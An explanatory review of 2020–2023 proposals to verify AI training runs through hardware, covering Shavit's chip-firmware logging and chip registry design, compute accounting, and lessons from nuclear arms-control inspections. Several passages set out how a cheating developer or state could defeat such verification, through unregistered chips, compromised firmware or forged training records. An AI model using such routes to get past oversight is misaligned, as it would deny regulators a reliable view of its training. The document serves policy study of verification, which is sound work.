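# Early proposals to monitor and verify AI training runs through hardware, 2020–2023

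## What verifying a training run means

Between 2020 and 2023 a small group of researchers in AI policy and computer security worked on a practical problem: how a government, or a body created by treaty, could find out what AI models a company or another country was training, and whether the training broke a rule. They looked to the hardware for an answer. Data and software are easy to copy and easy to hide. Computing hardware is tangible, and only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, which is why Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judge it the easiest input to AI for a regulator to get hold of. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out the most detailed design of the period in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model of 2022.)

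Much of the motive for verification was distrust between rivals. Two companies, or two countries, might both prefer to spend longer testing a dangerous kind of model, or not to build it at all, and still press ahead because neither can tell whether the other is holding back. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that this uncertainty could cause an agreement to fail even after states had settled on its terms.

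### Training runs and the chips they occupy

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. The network processes a batch of data, then software measures the error in its output and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This process repeats, batch after batch, for thousands or millions of updates, and the final weights define the trained model.

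Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Training runs use AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. Shavit distinguishes them from the graphics cards in gaming computers mainly by the speed of the links between chips.

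An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the October 2023 US executive order on AI, takes about 1.16 million chip-days, or about 3,170 years on a single H100.

Chips in real training runs work well below their peak speed. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they did useful computation at 38 to 43 percent of their theoretical peak. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, one of the rates Meta measured with all 16,384 running, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or nearly six months on a cluster of that size.

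The developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, or finish sooner by using more, but both options have limits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor investment, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in nine months at Meta's rate takes more than 10,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, which in theory could do the same work in two days, though no run divides perfectly among so many chips.

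The chips also have to work as one machine. Meta's model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least eleven chips just to hold the weights. Software splits the model across the chips, which exchange results at every update. If one chip fails, the whole job may have to restart, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A large run therefore needs fast networks and a heavy power supply, usually in one place, which makes it hard to conceal entirely.

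The compute used in large training runs has grown quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which Shavit calculated would occupy ten H100s for a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

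### How to count the operations

There are two usual ways to calculate training compute. The first uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 405 billion weights needs around 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, and 10^26 FLOP is enough to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. The European Union accepts records based on either method under its AI Act, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

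Someone checking a developer's claims can compare two estimates of the computation used, one based on the declared model and the other on how busy the developer's chips were. If the model accounts for 10^25 operations but the chips were busy enough to perform ten times as many, the remaining operations need an explanation.

It is less clear which operations belong in the total, and a limit stated in FLOP means little until the parties agree on this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found no standard way of measuring the total. Developers first train a model on a large body of general data (pre-training) and then refine it in later stages. In 2024 the refining usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, so leaving it out did little harm. The omission matters more now because, according to Epoch AI, reasoning training and the generation of artificial training data can use significant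 compute that existing rules often miss.

### Why watching the building is not enough

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, which show their location, power capacity and construction dates. Changes in power use might even reveal that a big training job is under way, since Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when all its chips paused or restarted together.

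Two companies can use the same chips in the same arrangement for the same number of weeks, one to train a model that helps chemists and the other to train one that breaks into computer networks. As Shavit puts it, the two runs "at most differ in the code and data they use". The chips can also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling. A government that can see only buildings and shipments can't tell these uses apart, so it is left with blunt choices. Shavit's example is the US export controls of October 2022, which cut off high-performance chips to China regardless of what a particular buyer planned to do with them, partly out of concern about weapons and human rights abuses. Nuclear inspectors had already faced a version of this problem, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb.

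The proposals focus on the training run itself, which requires thousands of chips. Waiting until the run has finished would not help, because the model's owner can then copy the weights without leaving a trace, and running a model takes far less equipment than training it.

### The Prover and the Verifier

Shavit describes the problem with two roles common in cryptography. The Prover trains models and must show the Verifier that it followed the rules. The Verifier can ask the Prover to disclose information or produce chips for inspection, but the Prover's data, training settings and weights are secrets worth protecting. The task is to find the smallest set of demands that would expose a violation with high probability without revealing those secrets.

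How hard verification is depends on what kind of cheater the Verifier expects. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that would break the rules for gain, but only if it could still appear compliant afterwards. The Verifier therefore needs only a good chance of catching such a party, and Shavit's examples aim for 90 percent. The assumption excludes a state that expels the inspectors and trains its model openly. In that case, a verification system can at best give early warning. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation.

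In domestic oversight, the Verifier is a government and the Prover is a company on its territory. The government can demand records, send inspectors and impose fines or criminal penalties, much as it does with financial firms. No such authority exists between states. The Prover may itself be a government, with professional hackers and perhaps influence over the firms that make the chips, and it admits inspectors only because it gets something in return, usually the right to inspect the other side. A method that works for a domestic regulator can therefore fail between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for tools that nobody has built yet.

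Monitoring, verification and enforcement are different tasks, though papers in this literature often conflate them. Monitoring collects information, such as who owns which chips and how hard the chips are working. Verification compares that information with a rule and with what the Prover has declared, and reaches a judgement. Enforcement acts on that judgement through a fine, a sanction, or a technical block that stops the chips from running. An overseer has much less power over a chip that can only keep a log than over one the overseer can switch off. Baker, Kulp and colleagues urge caution about devices that both verify and enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

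Baker, Kulp and colleagues also divide verification into two parts. The Verifier has to establish that the Prover accurately described the computing it declared, and that it did no other large-scale computing. The first check is of little use without the second, because a Prover could keep perfect records in one data centre and break the rules in another.

### Chip, data centre and supply chain

Shavit's design covers both parts by acting in three places.

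The chip's firmware, low-level software from the manufacturer, would occasionally log a trace of the weights in the chip's memory. Security features in the hardware would show that the owner had not replaced the firmware.

The Prover would keep a record of each run at the data centre, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. The Verifier cannot interpret the trace on a chip without this record, which it uses to test whether the declared run would have produced that trace.

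Governments would track every AI chip from the factory to its owner and keep a register, so that the Verifier knows which chips exist and can inspect a random sample.

Each measure depends on the others. If the register omits some chips, the Prover can train on those and present clean logs from the rest. If the firmware is compromised, the Verifier can find every chip and still learn nothing from them. A Prover who can forge a convincing record can pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one.

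### What the rules might require

The researchers mostly avoided saying what the rules should be, and wanted a system that could support many different rules. Shavit lists what a Verifier might learn about a run: its total compute, properties of the data (such as whether the text included code for attacking computers), the training settings, and how well the finished model scores on agreed tests.

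The lightest kind of rule would require developers to report any run above a certain size to a regulator. The Verifier would mainly need to confirm the total compute and that no runs went unreported.

Approval rules go further and require permission before a run starts. In Baker's example, a handful of leading countries agree that any training run with high-risk characteristics needs advance approval from an independent safety auditor. The Verifier would have to inspect more often to catch an offender while training was still under way.

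Limits forbid a run outright or require it to stop at a certain point, such as an amount of compute or a level of ability. Baker imagines a rule that training must end once a model reaches a set score on a test of offensive hacking. To check whether a developer kept that rule, somebody has to test the model itself, because counting the operations used in training isn't enough.

Finally, a rule could allow the run but require safety measures, such as further training to make the model less prone to accidents. Shavit expected companies and governments to avoid such measures otherwise, because the upfront cost may be prohibitive. Once a rule has forced them to pay for the measures, they may prefer to use the safer version, and they need not fear that a rival is secretly avoiding this cost.

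Verifying compliance with such a rule does not show whether the rule would reduce the danger. A Verifier can establish that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without knowing whether 10^26 was the right limit.

### Main documents, 2020–2023

- **April 2020.** Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues publish *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. Secure hardware is among the proposals.
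- **February 2021.** Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* takes up the checking of arms control agreements on AI.
- **March 2021.** Hengrui Jia and colleagues publish *Proof-of-Learning*, a method for showing that a particular party trained a particular model.
- **August 2021.** Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark make the case for public monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*.
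- **October 2022.** The US Department of Commerce restricts exports of high-performance chips to China.
- **March 2023.** Shavit publishes the design for monitoring training runs through chips.
- **April 2023.** Baker publishes the companion study of nuclear verification.
- **October 2023.** President Biden signs the executive order on AI, with its threshold of 10^26 operations.

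## Nuclear verification and the first writing on AI arms control, before 2023

Nuclear arms control is the obvious source of experience in verifying agreements between rivals. Governments have more than fifty years of practice, under more than a dozen agreements that require verification. Baker counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War with such requirements, one on chemical weapons and one, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe.

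The nuclear agreements fall into three groups. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their civilian nuclear plants. Starting in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed a series of treaties limiting their own missiles, bombers and warheads, and each checked the other's compliance. The remaining treaties ban nuclear tests.

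### How inspectors check a nuclear agreement

Most checks begin with a declaration. Each non-nuclear state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which it reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. The state can lie, but a detailed lie is easier to catch than a vague one. If Russia reported only its total number of long-range missiles, the United States would need information about many Russian bases to disprove it. If Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base may be enough to expose a false number. Syria, which the IAEA suspected of building a secret reactor, said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the barite as being for filtering acid.

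At the declared site, inspectors rely heavily on simple methods, such as counting items, measuring them with tape measures and tipping cans to test their weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to catch subtler tricks. Someone stealing nuclear material could empty a few containers or skim a little from many. Quick, rough measurements across the whole store expose an emptied container. To catch skimming, inspectors measure a random sample precisely, and the sample can be small. If someone has skimmed from one container in ten, a random sample of 22 from a large store will include at least one skimmed container about 90 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. It typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

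Inspectors use seals and cameras to avoid repeating a count. They put material in containers that show any attempt to open them, or leave a video camera running where the material is stored. If there is no sign of access, last year's count still holds. A cheater could swap the real item for a copy, so inspectors also use unique identifiers, which are features that are hard to counterfeit quickly. Missiles and nuclear fuel assemblies are identified by serial numbers, and the IAEA builds more elaborate identifiers into its seals.

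The United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 monitors outside missile assembly plants on each other's territory, three plants in total. The monitors lived nearby, guarded the perimeter with fences and sensors, and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary, but they never went inside the plants. New START, the last of these treaties, dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

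All of this applies only to sites a state has declared. To monitor other sites, governments use national technical means, chiefly satellites, radar and distant sensors that they operate themselves. The first US–Soviet arms treaties relied on these alone, because the Soviets rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. Later treaties banned interference with this monitoring, such as jamming a satellite or draping nets over mobile missiles.

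Satellite images are often ambiguous, and a document from a foreign spy agency may be fake. Some agreements therefore allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to nearly any location in the country. They may wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, which checks it for particles of nuclear material that should not be there.

| Agreement | Methods of checking |
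|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a comprehensive safeguards agreement | Declarations, on-site measurement, samples, seals, cameras and checks of plant layouts, all at declared sites |
| The same, with an Additional Protocol | Wider declarations, and short-notice access to almost any location |
| SALT I interim agreement and Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | National technical means only |
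| INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Exchanges of data, a yearly quota of inspections, unique identifiers and national technical means; INF and START I also had monitors at factory gates |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) | None of its own; it leaned on START I |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Mainly the parties' own sensors |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | An international network of 300 sensor stations; challenge inspections if the treaty takes effect |

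### How well it worked

Baker found that the strongest widely used system in each group has had no known major failure. These systems are IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the sensor network for nuclear tests, and the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START.

The record is good but thin, because few states have tried to cheat against the strongest systems. The evidence is clearest for the sensor network, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Under the three US–Russian treaties, only the United States ever alleged a serious secret violation. It accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after Russia had started work on it. Baker tentatively judges that this was soon enough, since Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years later. However, detection did not save the treaty, and the United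 States withdrew. Any review of public evidence would also miss violations that stayed secret.

The older IAEA system has a much worse record. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the inspections did not find them. Iraq came closest to a weapon. Part of its programme operated in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting, and outsiders learned how far the programme had advanced only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

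The inspectors did what their agreements required, which was to check that material at declared sites stayed there. There is no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb worked at undeclared sites instead. Experts give several reasons why the negotiators left this gap, though Baker notes that these experts offer little evidence. The negotiators may have assumed that intelligence agencies would spot any secret plant, or that most countries could not build a whole fuel cycle on their own. Wider access for inspectors also looked politically impossible at the time. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would be open to the same kind of cheating.

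### The Additional Protocol and the need for tips

After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA negotiated a template for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol, to supplement a state's safeguards agreement. It requires the state to also declare other buildings on the same site as a nuclear plant (where Iraq had hidden its work), uranium mines and mills, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuges.

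The Additional Protocol also gives inspectors a practical way to follow up a suspicion. The older agreements allowed special inspections, but by custom the IAEA asked for one only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely did. Under the Protocol, it can visit the newly declared places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, but a state that cannot provide access to an undeclared location may offer other ways to settle the question, including access to places nearby.

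Each state must ratify the Additional Protocol separately, and many have declined. When Baker wrote, more than half of the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had adopted it. Even where the protocol applies, the IAEA can take years to conclude whether a state has undeclared nuclear activity. In its report on 2021, the agency was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force.

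Baker calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with the protocol in operation, and it denies having done so. The IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium particles at all of them, but it could not learn exactly what had happened because Iran's cooperation was limited.

Inspectors still need someone to tell them where to look. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Its ordinary procedures did not provide the first lead in any of these cases, although nearly all of them come from countries without an Additional Protocol in force. Governments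 choose whether to share intelligence with the IAEA and how much. The IAEA adds credibility, since other countries have good reason to doubt an accusation that rests on one government's secret sources.

Inspectors would probably depend on tips under an AI treaty too, but they would lose one of the IAEA's best tools, which is detecting the distinctive particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind. Training a model leaves no such residue in the building. Baker also points out that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what software does. But far fewer firms can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium, which makes secret production harder.

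### The first AI proposals were about weapons

The first writers on AI verification focused on software in weapons. In *AI Verification* (2021), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Matthew Mittelsteadt asked how an inspector could tell whether a machine such as a military drone contained AI, and which of its functions the AI could control. A typical rule to verify would require a human to make every decision to fire.

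Earlier writers had assumed that an inspector would need to see all of the drone's software, since any unexamined part might hide a program that controlled the weapon. No military would agree to that. Mittelsteadt proposed dividing the drone into a "verification zone", which releases the weapon and is open to inspectors, and "quarantine zones", which hold secret parts such as the operating system. Inspectors would not enter the quarantine zones and would assume they contain AI. They would then trace where the weapon gets its orders, and the drone would pass only if every firing command has to come from a human through parts they can see.

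Engineers could keep the zones apart by leaving them unconnected or by placing a short, readable program between them as a checkpoint. A checkpoint might let the navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block the instruction to fire. Mittelsteadt conceded that existing weapons are probably too interconnected to divide this way, and that opening parts of them to inspectors creates a security risk.

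A second method was to look for AI chips. If the weapon system has no AI chips and isn't connected to a part that has them, AI probably isn't controlling it. Checking the chips reveals less about the system than reading its code. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and they may be fast enough for a small drone. Mittelsteadt suggested using the method as a first check.

Whatever the inspectors find, the owner can change the software the next day. Mittelsteadt offered three ways to notice:

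- **Hashing.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. An inspector could keep the hash of the approved software and compare it on the next visit without ever holding the software itself.
- **Obfuscation.** The owner scrambles the code so that it still runs but nobody can understand it, and the inspector keeps a copy for comparison. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, estimated that the best methods then available would take about a day to crack.
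- **Stray radiation.** Electronics give off faint electromagnetic signals as they work. A sensor fixed to the drone would learn its normal pattern and raise an alarm if the pattern changed.

Hashing is the most mature of these, and Shavit's later design uses it for snapshots of model weights. But a matching hash shows only that the file the inspector received is unchanged, not that the machine is running that file and no other. The radiation sensor would avoid this problem because it takes its measurements while the machine is running. In a DARPA-funded study, a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. Mittelsteadt concluded that the same process could detect violations of an AI agreement "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt", but a malware test can't support a claim that strong. Nobody had built the sensor for this purpose, and Mittelsteadt listed difficulties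 including ageing circuits, nearby power lines, radar jamming and AI models that keep changing as they learn.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth were less hopeful about software in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A missile with AI can look the same as one without it. Inspectors could examine the code, but after they left, a state could update it across a whole arsenal far faster than it could build new missiles or an enrichment plant. They concluded that intrusive inspection will remain "a weak solution" unless somebody solves that problem.

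Continuous monitoring of the kind Mittelsteadt described might solve the problem, but Scharre and Lamberth saw a danger in it too. If a military improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the monitor would send an alert, and the other side could mistake a routine update for a violation.

They preferred rules that don't require knowledge of the code. For example, states that fear swarms of small armed drones with AI could ban all small armed drones. Cold War negotiators likewise banned whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to see than a warhead. States could also regulate visible behaviour, such as how an uncrewed ship acts near other ships. Such rules would not help with uses that outsiders cannot observe, such as AI in nuclear command.

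Training runs hardly appear in either work. Mittelsteadt wrote that the chips that matter for verification are those that run a finished system, and set aside the chips used to train it. Scharre and Lamberth put computing hardware last on their list of options. They suggested that states might restrict specialised AI chips through a nonproliferation regime, or restrict large-scale computing if they could observe or track it. Because a few countries control key steps in chip production, export controls could help, as when the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020. These measures would limit who can get computing power without checking what anyone trains with it.

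Seven months later, in the journal version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), Lamberth and Scharre repeat the verdict on software but add a long discussion of compute. They describe training as the most effective point at which to control access to AI through hardware, cite Shavit's design, and call for developers to report large training runs to US regulators. In the meantime, the United States had restricted chip exports to China, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, which they use as an example of a general-purpose model with abilities that matter for security. Most of the new material concerns how the United States can keep computing power away from its rivals, rather than how two rivals could check each other.

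### When monitoring helps the other side

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control of any kind is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If one rival needs to see more than the other can safely show, no inspection scheme will satisfy both, even when both would prefer to stop the arms race. Better instruments may not remove this difficulty.

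Nuclear negotiators have worked under this constraint for decades. START I let either side suspend nearly all inspections in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces, because inspectors who knew where the missiles were could help an enemy destroy them. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.

*Proving the Negative*, an article by Mark Daley (2026) in War on the Rocks, applies the trade-off to training runs. Its example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side might ask how many chips the other has, how it connects them, how busy they are, what traffic passes between them and what the training job consists of. The answers would also show how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data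 centres do national security work.

Daley uses a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to show why this is awkward. A missile silo is easy to recognise and sits apart from civilian life. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many legitimate trade secrets. A large training cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it has both civilian and military uses.

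Daley argues that AI makes the trade-off worse because it will also analyse what the monitors collect. Better analysis can find a hidden training run, but it can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state shared it. A series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. The state also worries about what future systems could learn from stored data, so it shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the other side more afraid of spying.

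The test-ban negotiations of 1963 support the political part of this argument. Early that year, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and how many inspections were enough was a political judgment. The governments had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

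Daley's claim that better analysis will shrink the room for agreement is more speculative, and Daley argues for it without citing a case in which it has happened. The US–Soviet record shows that the spiral isn't inevitable, since the Soviet Union refused all inspections in 1972 but accepted American monitors outside a missile factory fifteen years later. Baker is encouraged by this kind of gradual progress and thinks an AI agreement could start with weak checks and strengthen them. But this depends on somebody first developing ways to inspect chips without exposing what their owners do with them.

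Daley calls a very similar requirement "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it "conjecture" whether anyone could do the same for a whole monitoring system against a determined state.

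Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write about military AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, and mention Coe and Vaynman only briefly, as an objection to arms control. But they explain why the nuclear solutions are hard to copy. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors only had to determine which missile they were looking at, and they did so by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Any trained expert could check the measurement.

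No comparable measurement exists for whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz argue that methods for examining a model's inner workings are still too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. An inspector who wanted to judge a model's behaviour might therefore ask for its weights, code, training data and logs, which its owner most wants to protect. The amount of computation is easier to measure, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring it in military AI if research confirms that it tracks the risks. A rule about the size of a training run is therefore easier to agree on than a rule about what the model can do, because the inspector needs to learn less. However, size is only a rough guide to danger, and Daley notes that newer reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer when people use them, with no new training run to declare.

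## From verifiable claims to government monitoring of compute, 2020 to early 2023

A separate line of work began with efforts to make AI companies' promises verifiable. By 2020 many companies had adopted ethics principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could not tell whether a company was following them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) examined ways developers could support their statements with evidence. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and has 59 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. Four of them, Jack Clark and Girish Sastry (both then at OpenAI), Shahar Avin and Markus Anderljung, later helped write proposals for governments to monitor AI.

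Brundage and colleagues compare the problem to air travel. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. They argue that AI needs something similar, starting with "verifiable claims", which are statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. A customer might want evidence that a translation service keeps documents private. A developer might want evidence that its competitors are following good practice and not cutting corners, a worry that also drives arms control between states.

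The report makes ten recommendations, including outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. Three concern hardware, and two of those later mattered for monitoring.

### Security features for AI chips

Many ordinary processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that protects data and programs even from an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. In 2020 specialised AI chips had nothing equivalent. Researchers had trained small models inside enclaves on ordinary processors, with modest losses in speed and accuracy. In one test on an image-recognition network, each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. But the largest models need AI chips, and the chipmakers, many of them small companies, would have to pay for new security work with every new design.

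Brundage and colleagues asked industry and academia to develop these features together, or at least to agree on how best to use existing secure hardware. They saw particular promise in a guarantee that a model would never leave a given chip. The chip would support this guarantee through remote attestation, in which it signs a statement about what it is running.

These hardware features were mainly meant to protect privacy and prevent theft. For example, a hospital could check that a cloud company was unable to read its records, and a developer could check that nobody had copied its model. A government would have learned nothing from them about what anyone was training. Shavit later proposed using similar features to let a chip report to a Verifier, even though the chip's owner might want to deceive that Verifier.

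### Accounting for compute

Compute accounting means recording all the computation that goes into a project. It needs no new chips, because data centres already track how busy their machines are. In 2020, however, laboratories had no common accounting method, so their figures for similar projects could be impossible to compare.

Brundage and colleagues identified several reasons for this. Training software often uses mixed precision, storing some numbers in 8 or 16 bits and others in 32. An 8-bit operation needs much less circuitry than a 64-bit one, but a simple count treats them as equal. Projects may also run on several kinds of chip. Many start from a pretrained model, and it is unclear whether the compute used to train that model belongs in the new total. The developer may not know the figure, but leaving it out could let a developer divide a large project into stages and report only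 the last.

They argue that, with better accounting, an auditor might notice that a laboratory has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so discover undisclosed work. This is the earliest version of an idea that recurs in the later proposals.

Suppose the laboratory has 10,000 H100s and the project lasted 90 days. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the rate Meta achieved, those chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the laboratory reports 10^25 for the project, the auditor can ask how it used the other two-thirds or so of its capacity. The gap doesn't prove that the laboratory broke a rule, since the other chips may have been serving customers, running small experiments or standing idle.

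To make the comparison, the auditor must know how many chips the laboratory can use, including rented ones, but Brundage and colleagues do not explain how the auditor would find out. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, later treated the search for undeclared training runs as a separate problem.

Brundage and colleagues recommended only that one or more laboratories account for a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. They did not want to make comprehensive reporting compulsory, because it would cost money and might work only for simple projects. They were also unsure who should see the results. Companies have commercial secrets and government laboratories have security concerns, so the results might have to go to independent auditors.

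Brundage and colleagues saw one reason for optimism in the growing share of computing done in very large cloud data centres, because a few operators could introduce a standard that covered much of AI development. Cloud companies already ran know-your-customer checks to limit misuse of their services, and the researchers suggested extending these to AI.

### Monitoring from public information

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Clark, by then at Anthropic, proposed giving the task of gathering evidence to governments rather than companies. They argued that governments were making AI policy without the kind of regular data they use elsewhere, such as inflation figures for the economy or traffic counts for planning roads. Governments instead got their information by convening experts, which they considered too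 slow and haphazard.

Most of Whittlestone and Clark's examples concern finished products. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like this continuously.

Compute is a smaller part of the plan. Officials would read published research papers and estimate how much computation each result had taken. The estimates could show them which kinds of research were becoming expensive, roughly what the largest models cost and who could afford to train them. The main uses would be setting research budgets and comparing countries. But one suggested pilot project comes closer to regulation. It would track how much of the talent, data, computing power and means of producing that power each organisation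 controlled, so that policymakers knew whom to regulate and where they could intervene. Whittlestone and Clark thought changes in these inputs might give earlier warning than test scores or new products.

In a footnote, they also wrote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect, though they allowed that companies might share some confidential information about security threats. A government could therefore start at once, without new chips, new laws or the companies' help. But it would see only what companies chose to publish, usually after training had finished, so it could not use this method to detect a run that was about to begin or one that a company wanted to hide.

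### The evidence to the UK review

A year later, Whittlestone and Clark went further when a review commissioned by the UK government asked for evidence on how much computing power the country would need over the next decade. Whittlestone had moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They wrote their submission, *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022), with Avin, Cambridge researcher Katherine Collins, and Jared Mueller, Clark's colleague at Anthropic.

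Their first recommendation was to give academics more computing power, partly so that they could examine commercial models. The second was for the government to consider how to monitor and govern compute use in AI development generally, including in private companies.

The argument for monitoring compute is that models that need a lot of it are more likely to have wide effects that are hard to predict, so a government that waits for harm to appear may act too late. It needs earlier information and a way to intervene, and compute could provide both. Whittlestone and colleagues considered compute much easier to monitor than data, algorithms or talent, because it is fairly easy to quantify and a small number of companies supply and use most of it.

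They called their plan a "tiered" approach to "compute-indexed" monitoring and governance, meaning that the amount of oversight rises with the amount of compute. It would work differently for public and private computing:

- **Computing power supplied by the state.** Researchers who wanted a large allocation would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or let outsiders review their systems. Those who needed less would face fewer conditions.
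- **Training runs in private companies.** Companies would tell the government about runs above a very high threshold. The scheme could begin as a voluntary pilot with a few companies that were already committed to responsible development.
- **Everything else.** Smaller AI projects would carry no new duties, which was meant to fit the government's promise of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

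A compute threshold has a practical advantage over a capability threshold. The developer has to secure the chips before training starts, so it can tell the government a run's tier before anyone knows how capable the model will be. The plan also needed no new hardware, since the information would come from the developer's own records. But the government would have to trust the developer's figure, calculated by whatever method the developer preferred. The accounting problems of 2020 remained, and a legal threshold would give developers a reason to exploit them.

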